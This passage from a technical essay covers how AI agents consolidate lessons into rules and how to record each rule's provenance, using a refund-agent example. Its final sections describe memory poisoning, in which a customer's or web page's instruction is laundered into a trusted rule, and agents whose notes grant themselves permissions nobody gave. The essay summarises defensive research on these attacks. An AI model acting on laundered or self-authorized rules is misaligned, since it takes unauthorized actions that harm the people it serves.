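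Another cause is interference, in which a lesson loses the conditions under which it applies and misleads the agent on neighbouring tasks. The test used 15 consecutive tasks from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. A model that wrote lessons from the current task alone ended 203 points ahead of one that kept consolidating everything so far. A language-model judge found that overgeneral lessons built up about five times as fast in the cumulative memory, and useless ones about twenty times as fast. One overgeneral lesson recommends a lighter, a fire source or an oven for tasks in which a substance changes state, even though some of those tasks involve freezing.

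The last cause is overfitting to a narrow set of examples. When the model repeatedly saw puzzles from only one family, it continued to solve exact repeats but failed on simple variations. The project page illustrates this with a lesson about recolouring the largest object in a grid. The first version includes size, but after fifty rounds the lesson is to find the objects with the maximum value of some unnamed numeric attribute. This example seems to fit overgeneralization better, because the lesson has lost a detail. Either way, looking at one of the original puzzles would show that the missing attribute is size.

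A few bad lessons can outweigh the good ones. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, one memory contained eight workflows, one of which was to keep turning pages until a suitable item appeared, with no test for suitability. Removing that workflow raised GPT-5.4-mini's successful purchases from 7 to 14 out of 50 and GPT-5-mini's from 18 to 23, and both models turned fewer than half as many pages. These are single runs, but the change in behaviour is large and in the expected direction.

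### How many rules an agent can use

Jayaram and colleagues, the IBM team behind altk-evolve, studied how many rules an agent should see when a system keeps rules. They first asked a model for a small set of highly relevant rules. It produced twelve, which the team thought read well. In AppWorld, these raised DeepSeek-V3.2's task completion from 79.8% by 2.9 points, while all 191 rules from altk-evolve's usual consolidation raised it by 9.5 points.

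Jayaram and colleagues attribute the difference to the 144 rules that rest on a single lesson, which a summarizer tends to discard because each situation occurred only once. Their intermediate results suggest that these rules explain about half of it. The 47 rules with two or more supporting lessons gave a gain of 5.9 points, 3.0 more than the twelve rules in the compressed list. Adding the other 144 brought another 3.6 points, or six tasks out of 168. The team regards any difference under about five tasks as noise. The compressed list therefore seems to have lost useful content from the common lessons as well as the rare ones.

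The weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, did best with fewer rules. It completed 39.9% of tasks without memory, 51.2% with all 199 of its own rules, and 55.4% with about 29 rules that the software selected for each task, a difference of seven tasks between the last two. The team had no separate set of tasks for choosing a configuration, so the best figure for each model is probably slightly too high. In a second test, with IBM's CUGA agent and the model GLM-5.3-Flash, all 164 rules raised completion from 87.8% to 93.2%, while a subset of 29 made no clear difference.

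These experiments compare sets of rules with each other rather than with trajectories, but they fit the ARC-AGI results fairly well. In both cases, performance suffered when a model condensed experience aggressively. In these experiments, Altk-evolve also avoided the schedule that did the most harm in ARC-AGI Stream, because it consolidated a whole pool of lessons after the agent had finished its training tasks. Neither result shows that the surviving rules are true, and one of IBM's most frequently derived rules, about paging through search results, was wrong.

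The IBM results are an argument against deleting rare lessons from the archive. The best number of rules varies by model, and teams replace models often. A team that had kept only the set that worked best for gpt-oss-120b would have had little to give DeepSeek-V3.2. A team that keeps everything and selects rules at the time of use can change the selection later.

### The case for compression

Zhang and colleagues accept that raw histories grow without limit and are hard to combine into new procedures, so an agent will eventually need some abstraction. In one variant they tested, for example, the model added lessons without seeing the earlier ones, so it couldn't avoid repeating them. With batches of eight, it stored 4.8 times as many entries as a model that could see its earlier lessons, and the text eventually overran the context window.

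Duplicates cause trouble well before that. Jayaram and colleagues describe five tasks in which the agent learns by trial and error how an app's interface splits results into pages, and records the lesson each time. If the software then retrieves the five entries most similar to a new task, all five may be copies of this lesson, leaving no room for others. The team therefore considers consolidation necessary for useful retrieval, as well as a way to save money.

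That is a strong argument for removing duplicates from the prompt, but not from the archive. Altk-evolve drops redundant candidates when it selects rules for a task, and it could do this without deleting anything from storage.

A longer prompt also increases token use throughout a task, because the software sends it again at every step. All 191 rules increased DeepSeek-V3.2's token use per task by 78%, while the 47 better-supported rules increased it by 27%. Accuracy seems less of an obstacle. When Zhang and colleagues padded GPT-5.4's prompt with unsolved puzzles, increasing the padding from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000 lowered its score by only 3.6 points, which was not statistically significant. But GPT-5.4 scored 28.2% with the shorter padding, compared with 38.6% without memory in the ten-run experiment, so the first 99,000 tokens of irrelevant material may have done more harm than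 the next 690,000.

### Why a summary differs from a summary with a source

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) gives a general account of these trade-offs using ideas from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory about how much accuracy must be given up to store something in less space. The rate is the size of the compacted memory, and the distortion is the expected loss on later tasks. The aim is to keep distortion as low as possible with a memory of at most *B* bits.

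If the budget is smaller than the amount of information a question requires, some errors are unavoidable. Colaco and Lahjouji derive a lower limit for them:

*P*(error) ≥ (*H*(*Y*|*Q*) − *B* − 1) / log₂ *N*

Here *H*(*Y*|*Q*) is the uncertainty about the answer *Y*, in bits, for someone who knows only the question *Q*, and *N* is the number of possible answers. Suppose a shop sells 1,024 products, all equally likely to come back damaged, and an auditor asks which product led an agent to its rule about express replacements. The uncertainty is 10 bits. If the agent's memory holds only 3 bits about the product, enough to identify one of eight departments, the chance of error is at least (10 − 3 − 1) / 10, or 60%, whatever prompt or model is used. The actual chance of error is 127 in 128, because the agent has to guess among the 128 products in the right department.

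The problem is harder because a model usually condenses an episode before anyone has asked a question about it, so it has to spread the budget over all the questions that might come. Colaco and Lahjouji put the penalty for not knowing the question at roughly *H*(*Q*), the uncertainty about which question it will be. This matters especially for auditing, because consolidation prompts tell the model to keep whatever will help with future tasks, whereas an investigator may want to know who made a request or what a document said. A summary can therefore keep everything the agent needs and still omit almost everything the investigator needs.

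The lower limit assumes that whoever answers has only the compacted memory and the question. That assumption fails if the memory links to the intact trajectory, because the investigator can open the original once the question is known and look for the fact it asks about. Two identically worded rules can therefore differ greatly in value, depending on whether their sources still exist. Colaco and Lahjouji call this property reversibility and argue that it usually matters more than a clever method for choosing what to keep.

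A summary needs a link to the raw record, not just to another summary. Colaco and Lahjouji count a removal in MemGPT, a system that moves text between the context window and an external store, as irreversible whenever the stored copy is itself a summary. RAPTOR, a retrieval system for documents, avoids this loss by keeping the original passages at the bottom of its tree of summaries. Zep, which stores an agent's facts in a graph, marks an outdated fact as superseded instead of deleting it.

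Colaco and Lahjouji also predict that errors will grow faster than linearly when a system repeatedly summarizes its own summaries, and stay flat when it can retrieve the originals. The ARC-AGI results support the second prediction, since raw episodes kept their value, but not the first. When GPT-5.4 had to consolidate after every puzzle, its average accuracy was 51.8% at step 100, 41.0% at step 200 and 43.2% at step 400, so accuracy fell early and then levelled off.

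### When the evidence expires before the rule

Disk space is seldom a good reason to delete text. DeepSeek-V3.2 used about 148,000 tokens per AppWorld task without memory, or about 0.6 megabytes at roughly four bytes per token. The actual transcript is smaller, because the count includes text that the software sent more than once. Even at 0.6 megabytes each, a million episodes would take up about 600 gigabytes. Screenshots and recordings would need far more, and any archive needs people to secure it and control who can read it.

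Privacy is the more serious reason to delete the raw record. Trajectories from a customer-service agent contain names, addresses and complaints, and under the GDPR an organization may keep personal data only as long as its purpose for using the data requires. A general rule with no names in it is much easier to justify keeping. Organizations therefore usually delete the trajectories first and keep the rules without the evidence for them.

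Other rules require organizations to keep records. The EU AI Act does so for high-risk systems, which include some used in areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products. Under *Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's site, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article does not mention rules that a system derives from its own logs.

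According to *Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, providers must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the systems. Both articles make an exception where other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The six-month minimum therefore doesn't guarantee that the logs will exist, and it doesn't require an organization to delete them afterward.

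These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. It left the wording of the three logging articles unchanged. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment, known by that name, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Systems already on the market before the new dates generally fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether an agent rewriting its own rule store would count as such a change.

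The amended Act also lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for certain AI systems, order an operator to keep data and documents needed to assess compliance. Such an order can't recover trajectories that have already been deleted.

A rule may easily remain in use after the logs behind it are deleted. Altk-evolve, for example, has no mechanism for recognizing that a rule is out of date. Suppose an agent writes a rule in January with links to three episodes, and the company deletes its logs after six months. In December the agent still follows the rule, but the links are what programmers call dangling pointers, because the records they point to are gone. The identifiers still show how many episodes the rule came from and whether another rule shares them. But nobody can use them to check what happened in those episodes, so the rule became irreversible in July even though its text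 did not change.

A company could prevent this by keeping every trajectory for as long as some rule depends on it. But for a popular rule that merges hundreds of lessons, it would have to keep hundreds of customers' records indefinitely. The opposite policy is to retire a rule when its last source expires, unless newer episodes support it. This suits privacy law better and clears out old rules, but it discards rare lessons, which may not recur within six months. Those lessons contributed part of the gain in IBM's tests.

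A company could also keep a redacted extract of each source, without the customer's details but with the relevant actions and tool results intact. This is probably the most practical compromise for personal data. But an extract is another summary, and someone has to decide what to include before knowing what an investigator will ask. If the company removes the product name because it might identify a customer, nobody can later tell whether the rule about express replacements came from a single faulty product.

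## Recording the sources when a rule is written

A company must know a rule's sources before it can retire the rule when the last source expires, or keep an extract of each source. The best time to record the sources is when a model writes the rule, because the software has just put them into the model's prompt.

### A refund agent with six episodes

Consider an invented agent that handles refunds for an online shop. It completes six episodes, and a model writes one lesson from each.

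| Episode | What happened | Who judged it a success |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | A plate arrived cracked. The agent asked for a photo, then refunded the customer. | The shop's refunds team |
| e2 | A coat arrived torn. The agent asked for a photo, then refunded the customer. | The shop's refunds team |
| e3 | A lamp arrived broken. The agent asked for a photo, then refunded the customer. | A language model that read the transcript |
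| e4 | A refund failed because the customer's card had expired. The agent offered store credit. | The payment system, which confirmed the credit |
| e5 | A refund failed because the customer had closed the account. The agent offered store credit. | The payment system, which confirmed the credit |
| e6 | A $20 kettle arrived dented. The warehouse had closed for stocktaking, so the agent refunded the customer without asking for the kettle back. | The customer, who gave the chat five stars |

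A consolidation step turns the six lessons into three rules:

- G1, from e1, e2 and e3: ask for a photo before refunding a damaged item.
- G2, from e4 and e5: if a refund to the customer's card or account fails, offer store credit.
- G3, from e6: refund cheap items without asking for them back.

Later the agent builds a skill, S, from G1 and G3. When a cheap item arrives damaged, an agent following S asks for a photo and then refunds the customer without a return. The origin set of S is the union of the origin sets of G1 and G3, {e1, e2, e3} ∪ {e6} = {e1, e2, e3, e6}.

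G3 is a bad rule. The agent skipped the return in e6 only because nobody was at the warehouse to receive it, and the rule leaves that out. G3 sounds as plausible as G1, and S now includes G3's advice.

### What to store with each rule

The origin set would lead a reader from G3 to e6, but that doesn't help if the shop has already deleted the transcript. A fuller record of G3 might look like this:

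| Field | Entry for G3 |
|---|---|
| Origin set | e6 |
| Outcome and judge | Success, by customer rating |
| Model and prompt | The model version that wrote the lesson, and the prompt it received |
| Time | The date of e6, and the date the model wrote the rule |
| Applicability conditions | Warehouse closed; item cost $20 |
| Rules in force during e6 | None |
| Authority | None; no policy or supervisor had approved refunds without returns |

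Who judged an episode matters as much as the verdict. A customer who got a refund and kept the kettle will probably rate the agent highly, but that rating doesn't show that the shop would approve. IBM's altk-evolve takes its verdict from the benchmark's evaluator, never from the model's own account of how it did. Jayaram and colleagues acknowledge that a production log rarely has such an authoritative verdict. Their software also labels each merged rule as based on successes, failures or both. For G1, that label wouldn't show that the refunds team approved e1 and e2 but only a language model approved e3. A developer can avoid this by storing the verdict and the judge for each episode instead of for each rule.

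Recording the model and prompt that produced each rule lets developers find other rules with the same fault. If they discover that one version of an extraction prompt tends to drop conditions, they can list every rule it produced. In altk-evolve, the same model generally runs the agent, writes the lessons and merges them, so a weakness in that model could affect all three steps.

It is better to record both when an episode happened and when the rule was written, because a rule written today may come from an episode last winter. *MIRIX-2.0* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores the time of an event separately from the time someone mentioned it or the system wrote it down.

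Applicability conditions are the hardest field to fill in, because nobody knows for certain which circumstances mattered. One approach is to record the circumstances without deciding which ones matter. *Analytic Concept-Centric Memory for Agentic Embodied Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot memory that records an object's state before and after each action and links some skills to those entries. The refund agent's software could save the warehouse status and the item's price from the shop's systems. A model could then propose which of these facts limit the rule, and a reader could check the proposal against them.

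If the rules in force during an episode are recorded, readers can tell whether the episode is independent evidence for a rule. *Experience Makes Skillful* (2026) describes a medical agent whose software retrieves a few skills before each case and gives the agent their text and identifiers. The text goes into the prompt at each step but not into the stored conversation, so a log of the conversation alone might not show which skills the agent saw. The identifiers don't show which skills the agent followed, because it may ignore or override any of them. A model has to compare the skills with the trajectory to find that out.

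Developers can describe these links with PROV DM, the W3C data model for provenance, which has a standard vocabulary of entities, activities and agents. G1 and the three lessons behind it are entities. The merge is an activity that used the lessons and generated G1. The model that did the merging is an agent, which in PROV can be any responsible person, organization or software. A shared vocabulary lets one company's auditing tool read another's records, though those records may still be wrong.

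A derivation link also doesn't show that the source justifies the result. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance in agents, distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from events that only influenced it. Episode e6 influenced G3, but it doesn't support a rule about ordinary weeks.

### Why ordinary code should carry the record

The simplest design would give each rule one field for the identifier of its source. Zep (2026), whose product stores an agent's facts in a graph, explains that one pointer is enough in a data warehouse, where a conventional program copies or transforms a known value, but not for a language model, which may draw on several sources at once and produce a sentence that matches none of them. Later the software may merge two records, for example when it identifies "J. Smith" and "John Smith" as the same person, or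 new information may replace the old. A rule therefore needs a set of links that has to be updated whenever the rule changes.

Some designs rely on the model to record the sources. The consolidation prompt in *H-Mem* (2026) requires the model to return each merged memory with a list of at least two source identifiers. This is easy to build, but a model can omit an identifier, repeat one or copy it wrongly. If it returned e1, e2 and e4 as the sources of G1, the list would be long enough and every identifier would be genuine, but one source would be wrong and another missing.

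The risk of a copying error grows with the number of sources. For a rule with 200 source episodes, the model would have to copy 200 identifiers correctly at every merge. When Jayaram and colleagues asked reasoning models to consolidate hundreds of lessons in one call, the models ran out of output space and returned incomplete data. Code that looks up the parent rules' sources in a database can copy 200 identifiers as reliably as two.

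### OpenClaw's design

OpenClaw's developers adopted this approach when they repaired the missing links described earlier. They state the principle in their plan as "the model never carries provenance". The software keeps a database table with one row for each source session linked to a memory entry. Each row also records the agent, the time and a class of origin, such as owner or untrusted.

The process has four steps:

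1. When the software forms a candidate memory from lines of a session, it writes a row with that session's identifier.
2. During consolidation, the model returns the new text, the earlier entries it replaces or absorbs, and one of three actions: added, merged or superseded.
3. Code updates the table. An added entry gets new rows, a merged entry gets the union of its parents' rows, and when one entry supersedes another, the old entry's rows move to the new one.
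4. Code deletes rows that no surviving entry needs.

If the refund agent used this system and each episode were a separate session, a merge of G1 and G3 would have rows for e1, e2, e3 and e6, even if none of them appeared in the model's text.

The code still relies on the model to name the earlier entries involved in a merge. If the model borrows a phrase from an entry it doesn't name, the code will copy an incomplete set of sources. A developer could guard against this by also logging everything in the model's prompt. The log would include every entry the model could have drawn on, while the model's own list would show which entries it reported using. Wang and colleagues recommend noting how each provenance record was produced, which here would mean marking whether code logged a link or the model reported it.

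This design has shipped in OpenClaw *v2026.8.1*, whose release notes list session provenance among the memory improvements, along with fixes for several gaps. One gap let facts that a user had asked the software to forget survive in the history of earlier consolidations. OpenClaw now also keeps source rows for new excerpts in that history, because an old copy of a memory needs its sources as much as the current one does.

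Some entries, such as handwritten notes and older memories, still have no source rows. According to the plan, missing provenance never blocks recall or affects which memories the software retrieves. It only limits which memories a user can delete by source, and the deletion report lists the entries it can identify as having no recorded sources. (Separate trust labels can keep some text out of the agent's automatic context.)

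This policy preserves users' existing memories when they upgrade, but it also lets an unsourced entry influence the agent as much as a well-documented one. That is probably acceptable for a personal assistant that remembers someone's favourite restaurant. A company whose agent issues refunds might reasonably require sources for any rule about money and let the agent recall everything else without them.

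OpenClaw's table also has no fields for outcomes, prompts or the conditions under which a rule applies, all of which an auditor of rules would want. It belongs to the memory plugin, not to the separate skill store. According to the plan, the table is modeled on a retired one named `skill_workshop_proposal_origin_runs`. The name suggests that OpenClaw once linked proposed skills to the runs behind them.

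### Checking that no lesson disappears

Altk-evolve's check on its support counts is a form of double-entry bookkeeping. If consolidation turns *n* lessons into rules *g*₁ to *g*ₖ, then

support(*g*₁) + … + support(*g*ₖ) = *n*

For the refund agent, the total is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. If the model left out the lesson from e5, the total would be 5 until the software restored that lesson as a separate rule. If the code counted e2 twice, the total would be 7.

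The check also has to work when merges are repeated. After getting incomplete output, Jayaram and colleagues split the lessons into smaller groups and repeated the consolidation until nothing more merged. In later rounds the inputs may already be merged rules, so the code must add up their support instead of counting each rule as one. If G1 later absorbs a rule with a support of two, the result should have a support of five.

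Comparing totals alone can miss errors that cancel out. If a program without altk-evolve's other safeguards dropped the lesson from e5 and counted e2 twice, the total would still be 6. A stricter check would give every lesson an identifier and require each identifier to appear in exactly one rule. This takes little more work, and a developer would use the same lists to build an origin set.

Support and origin sets need separate records because one episode can contribute several lessons to a rule. OpenClaw makes a similar distinction when it imports old sessions. If several contain the same claim, it keeps them all as sources but doesn't count the repetition as extra evidence.

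The rule about totals doesn't apply to skills. S draws on G1 and G3, but both rules stay in the store, so adding the four lessons S comes from to the total would give 10 lessons for an agent that has only had six. For a skill, the useful check is whether its origin set contains those of all its parents.

### Which sources a skill needs

An origin set such as {e1, e2, e3, e6} shows which episodes contributed to S, but not what happens to S if one of them turns out to be wrong. If e3 is wrong, two episodes still support G1, and S is unaffected. But G3 depends on e6 alone, so if e6 is wrong, S loses the reason for its second step.

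Database researchers solved a version of this problem. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, tag every row of a database with a variable and combine the variables whenever a query combines the rows. They use addition where a result could come from either of two rows, and multiplication where it requires both. The result is a polynomial that records how the answer came about. (A semiring is a set with addition and multiplication that follow most of the usual rules of arithmetic but need not allow subtraction or division.)

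In one example, two answers depend on the same two rows, *r* and *s*. The polynomial for the first is 2*r*² + *rs*, and for the second it is 2*s*² + *rs*. The first can be derived from *r* alone, in two ways that each use *r* twice, or from *r* and *s* together. Every derivation of the second uses *s*. If *s* turns out to be unreliable, only the first answer can still be derived. The origin set doesn't show this difference, because it is {*r*, *s*} for both answers.

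For the refund agent's skill, the polynomial is

S = (e1 + e2 + e3) · e6

To find out what happens when an episode drops out, replace it with 0 and the others with 1:

- With all six episodes, (1 + 1 + 1) · 1 = 3.
- Without e3, (1 + 1 + 0) · 1 = 2.
- Without e6, (1 + 1 + 1) · 0 = 0.

The number is how many ways S can still be derived, so S still holds without e3 but not without e6. It would also fail if e1, e2 and e3 were all removed. Green and colleagues prove that such polynomials are the most general record of this kind. Substituting values for a polynomial's variables gives simpler annotations, such as a count or a yes-or-no answer.

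A developer who doesn't want polynomials could instead store the sufficient combinations of sources, which for S are {e1, e6}, {e2, e6} and {e3, e6}. *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2026) calls this form the why semiring. It calls the flat set of sources, which is what an origin set is, the lineage semiring.

The method works less well when new information can cancel old information. According to *Data Flow Control* (2026), researchers have no universally accepted way to write provenance polynomials for operations such as difference, which returns the rows of one table that are not in another. This problem is common in agent memories because new facts often override old ones. *TOKI* (2026) adapts semiring provenance to one such case. When its software resolves a contradiction between two stored facts, it writes an audit record that lets a person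 recover the overridden fact.

### What a model's merge leaves out

A database can write the polynomial because the query specifies each operation. A model that merges three lessons takes in text and returns text, with no step that corresponds to addition or multiplication. The formula for S assumes that any one of e1, e2 and e3 would have produced G1 by itself, which is reasonable here only because the three lessons have the same content.

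Suppose instead that the agent learned from e1 to ask for a photo, from e2 to check that the photo shows the order number, and from e3 to check the photo's date. A model might merge these lessons into the rule "ask for a dated photo that shows the order number". That rule needs all three episodes, so its polynomial is e1 · e2 · e3. Its origin set and support would be the same as before, and OpenClaw's software would record the same action, "merged".

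Altk-evolve's instruction to merge only equivalent lessons comes closest to settling the question, because equivalent lessons are alternatives. But this depends on the model following the instruction, which cannot be checked from any count. H-Mem requires two sources, which implies another formula. If a memory has three sources and needs any two of them, its polynomial is e1·e2 + e1·e3 + e2·e3, and it survives the loss of one source but not of two.

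Without this information, developers have to make an assumption. When someone deletes a source in Zep's system, a fact disappears only if no other source supports it, so the system treats sources as alternatives. OpenClaw removes an entry if any of its sources is on the deletion list, as if the entry needed all of them. Zep's approach would wrongly keep the refund skill S after the loss of e6. OpenClaw's would delete S after the loss of e3, which is unnecessary but safer if the purpose is to remove someone's data.

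Developers could ask the model which sources it needed, but its answer would be unverified too. They could also repeat the merge with every non-empty subset of the lessons. This is feasible for three lessons, which have seven such subsets, but ten lessons have 1,023. In addition, a model may merge the same lessons differently each time.

### Soar's dependency traces

An older kind of system could work out a rule's conditions from a record of its own reasoning. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) describes Soar as one of the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures, which are general designs for intelligent programs. Soar uses explicit if-then rules. When they don't settle what to do next, it opens a subproblem, called a substate, and reasons there until it has a result.

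Soar then learns from the episode by a process called chunking. It starts from the result and finds the rule that produced it and the facts that rule tested. It then finds the rules that produced those facts, and continues until it reaches facts from outside the substate. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, with variables in place of particular objects, and the result becomes its action. Soar's *Procedural Knowledge Learning* explains that Soar adds the new rule to its memory at once, so next time it can reach the result in a single step.

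If the refund agent had been a Soar program, it might have skipped the return in e6 because one of its rules tested whether the warehouse was closed. Soar would have traced the decision back to the closure and written a new rule that applied only when the warehouse was closed. The new rule would not have included the kettle's colour, because nothing in the reasoning tested it. Truth maintenance, a method for withdrawing conclusions when their premises fail, relies on the same kind of trace.

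A language model leaves no comparable trace. It can write an explanation of why it skipped the return, but the explanation is generated text and may omit the real cause. Soar's trace is also limited, because it includes only facts that its rules explicitly test. If its programmers had never represented stocktaking, Soar would have learned the same overgeneral rule. For a language-model agent, software can at least log each tool result that the model received before it acted. In e6 that log would include the message that the warehouse was closed, along with many facts that had no effect.

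### When the origin set includes almost everything

If merged rules take the union of their origin sets, the order of merges doesn't affect the final set. But a union can never be smaller than the sets that go into it, so origin sets tend to grow as rules are merged. If each round merges rules three at a time and their sources never overlap, a rule has 3 source episodes after one round, 27 after three and 243 after five. OpenClaw's documentation warns that long revision histories "can retain growing origin sets".

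Keeping the intermediate steps makes a large set of sources easier to use. If the record shows that S came from G1 and G3, a reader who doubts the advice about returns can go to G3 and from there to e6, without reading the three episodes about photos. OpenClaw copies the source sessions to the merged entry and eventually deletes the parents' rows, so its users get only the combined list.

Huang and colleagues limit the growth by merging less. Their system, MIRIX-2.0, keeps complete records and builds a graph over them as an index. When a model decides that two names in the graph refer to the same person or place, the software combines the lists of records that mention them. It doesn't change the records or the individual facts, so each fact still points only to the records it came from. This works for names because the software can join two labels without rewriting anything. The method is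 harder to apply to general rules, which are useful because they combine several episodes in new words.

A rule also acquires indirect sources when it draws on an episode in which the agent followed another rule. Suppose the refund agent follows S in a seventh episode, e7, and the refund to the customer's card fails. The agent offers store credit, and the lesson from e7 goes into G2. Since S shaped that episode, the episodes behind S also join the origin set of G2, which grows from {e4, e5} to {e1, e2, e3, e4, e5, e6, e7}, every episode the agent has had. A shop that deleted every rule with e6 in its origin set would lose G2, even though the kettle had no bearing on its advice about store credit.

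## Keeping untrusted content from becoming a trusted rule

An origin set shows an investigator where a rule came from, but it doesn't stop the agent from following a rule that began as a stranger's remark. Suppose a customer writes to the refund agent about a cracked vase and mentions that the shop refunds fragile items without a return. After the agent closes the case, a model writes the lesson "Refund fragile items without asking for a return". That sentence reads like shop policy or something the agent worked out itself. The customer may have lied or confused this shop with another, and the stored rule would be the same either way.

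### How a summary changes apparent authorship

In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) study this effect to defend against it. A model condenses an episode into a note that keeps an instruction but omits that the instruction came from a web page, an email or a chat message. In one example, a web page recommends resuming a certain workflow for future monitor setups. The model stores this as a "user workflow memory", and in a later task the workflow looks like the user's own habit.

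One study tested six small open-weight models with a prompt that asked for helpful notes but not for a record of sources. Some test cases came from templates, and others used AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. A note counted as laundered if it presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed.

| Model that wrote the notes | Templates: laundered | Templates: unauthorized action followed | AgentDojo: laundered | AgentDojo: unauthorized action followed |
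|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 86.7% | 26.7% | 95.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7% | 86.7% | 99.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 56.7% | 100% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 93.3% | 100% | 49.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 90.0% | 80.0% | 96.9% | 5.2% |

The AgentDojo columns show why counting harmful actions isn't enough. With Qwen2.5-3B, only 8.3% of cases led to an unauthorized action, but 99% of the model's notes misrepresented where the content came from, and those notes would stay in memory for later tasks.

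These models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones raise a claim's authority less often, mainly because they record fewer claims. Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of conversations in which the same claim comes from the user in one version and from a source without the necessary authority in the other. Across seven recent models, the notes raised the claim's authority in 17.8% of the unauthorized versions, preserved its status in 8.2%, and omitted the claim in the remaining 74%. So when a model kept the claim, it raised its authority about two times in three. Requiring models to keep the claim increased the overall rate from 17.8% to 55.8%. Also telling them to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement cut it to 9.9%. That is an easy improvement, but an error rate of about one in ten is too high for an agent that pays out money.

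Consolidation can remove a claim's uncertainty as well as its source. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), two memory products turned a casual remark that someone was reportedly an administrator into a statement of fact, in all five phrasings tested. Changing the model behind one of the products made little difference. Unauthorized rules can also arise without an outsider. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes agents whose own notes create permissions that nobody gave. The refund agent could do this by recording a supervisor's one-afternoon waiver as a standing rule.

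### Judging a note by its wording

Xu and colleagues compared ways of catching laundered notes before the agent acts on them. They converted 726 recorded AgentDojo runs into scenarios and added 20 distracting notes to each. Of these scenarios, 629 had an unauthorized action and 97 had an action the user had confirmed.

| How the software judged the notes | Unauthorized actions carried out | Confirmed actions carried out |
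|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 100% |
| Block suspicious content, such as web addresses and payment terms | 51.8% | 77.3% |
| Infer the source from the wording, strictly | 0% | 0% |
| Infer the source from the wording, leniently | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Look up the recorded source | 0% | 99.0% |

For the last row, the software stores each note's source and trust level in fields that the model can't write to. Before a tool call, ordinary code finds the notes that support the call's arguments and compares their trust levels with the call's risk. An outside source is enough for a search, but a payment, deletion or password change needs a recorded confirmation from the user.

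The zero in that row is close to guaranteed, because every legitimate action in the test had a confirmation on record and no illegitimate one did. Code only had to check the record to tell them apart. The failure of the two methods that infer the source from wording is more informative, since one blocks everything and the other blocks almost nothing. Writing the source into the note doesn't solve the problem either. When Zhan and colleagues did this, unauthorized actions fell only from 50.3% to 40.5%, whereas adding a correct label in a separate field reduced them to 2.7%.

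Wording alone can't show whether a claim is authorized, because any method that looks only at the text must give identical notes the same label, even if one came from the shop's manager and the other from a customer. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, action models given notes without source information acted on unauthorized and authorized claims at nearly the same rate (50.3% and 49.4%).

### Louck's origin-bound labels

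Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, proposes to fix a note's label when the software stores it, according to the channel on which the data arrived. The channels are the user's prompt, an authenticated tool, the agent's own writing, and everything else, which counts as untrusted. Anything derived from stored material inherits the least trusted label among its sources:

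label(rule) = min {label(*s*) : *s* is a source of the rule}

The rule about fragile items draws on the shop's order system, the agent's own notes and the customer's message, so it stays labeled "untrusted" however many times a model rewrites it. Likewise, if a trusted tool receives untrusted text, its output is untrusted.

An untrusted value can determine a consequential action, such as a payment, only if at least two independent trusted parties confirm it or the user approves that exact action with a single-use authorization. Independent parties must have separate identities and administrators and share no upstream data. Ten customers who describe the same refund policy therefore do not count as confirmation.

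Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (*ClawMMU*, 2026) state the principle as "authority never lifts itself" and trace the inheritance rule to a 1977 integrity policy by Kenneth Biba. Their design, which nobody has implemented yet, is stricter than Louck's because it treats the model itself as an untrusted source. Every rule an agent writes therefore stays at the lowest level until its owner approves it.

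Louck proves three results about a small model of agent memory with three storage slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted parties. A program checked every state the model can reach.

1. Any check that relies on a note's content, or on a source link inferred from content, will in some reachable state permit an action it should block. The counterexample is short: the agent stores untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on the paraphrase.
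2. Without labels fixed at the time of writing, the design is insecure.
3. With such labels, and with the two routes above as the only ways to raise them, none of the 3,270 reachable states is insecure.

The third result assumes that every label is correct on arrival, that an attacker can't forge labels or control the channel for user approvals, and that the trusted parties are independent. Most of the difficulty lies in these assumptions. The modelled agent can act only when the security condition already holds, so the proof mainly confirms that nothing bypasses the check. When Louck simulated two compromised but independent parties, 67% of attacks succeeded. The second result shows only that this design fails without its labels, though Louck's word for it, "necessary", might suggest that every design would. The extension to larger memories and longer histories rests partly on an argument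 by hand.

The first result doesn't apply to origin sets if ordinary code logs the sources, because the links then don't depend on wording. Louck's inheritance rule already needs such a log. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a system that keeps an "external" label on derived entries from one session to the next, but according to Louck, it relies on a model to attribute entries to sources and trusts an entry when the attribution is inconclusive. Across eight models, laundered content caused an unauthorized action in 68% of tests with no defence, 47% with Louck's version of this approach, and none with origin-bound labels.

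A more serious limitation for learned rules is that the check protects only particular values in a tool call, such as the account that receives a payment. When the refund agent follows the rule about fragile items, the call would pass the check because the order number and the customer's card both come from the shop's own systems. The untrusted rule affects only the decision not to ask for the vase back. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that anything in the prompt may influence which tool a model calls. A developer could partly fix this by giving the refund tool an argument for whether a return is required, so that code could trace that value to its source. Otherwise the software has to control which rules the agent reads.

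### What cautious labels cost

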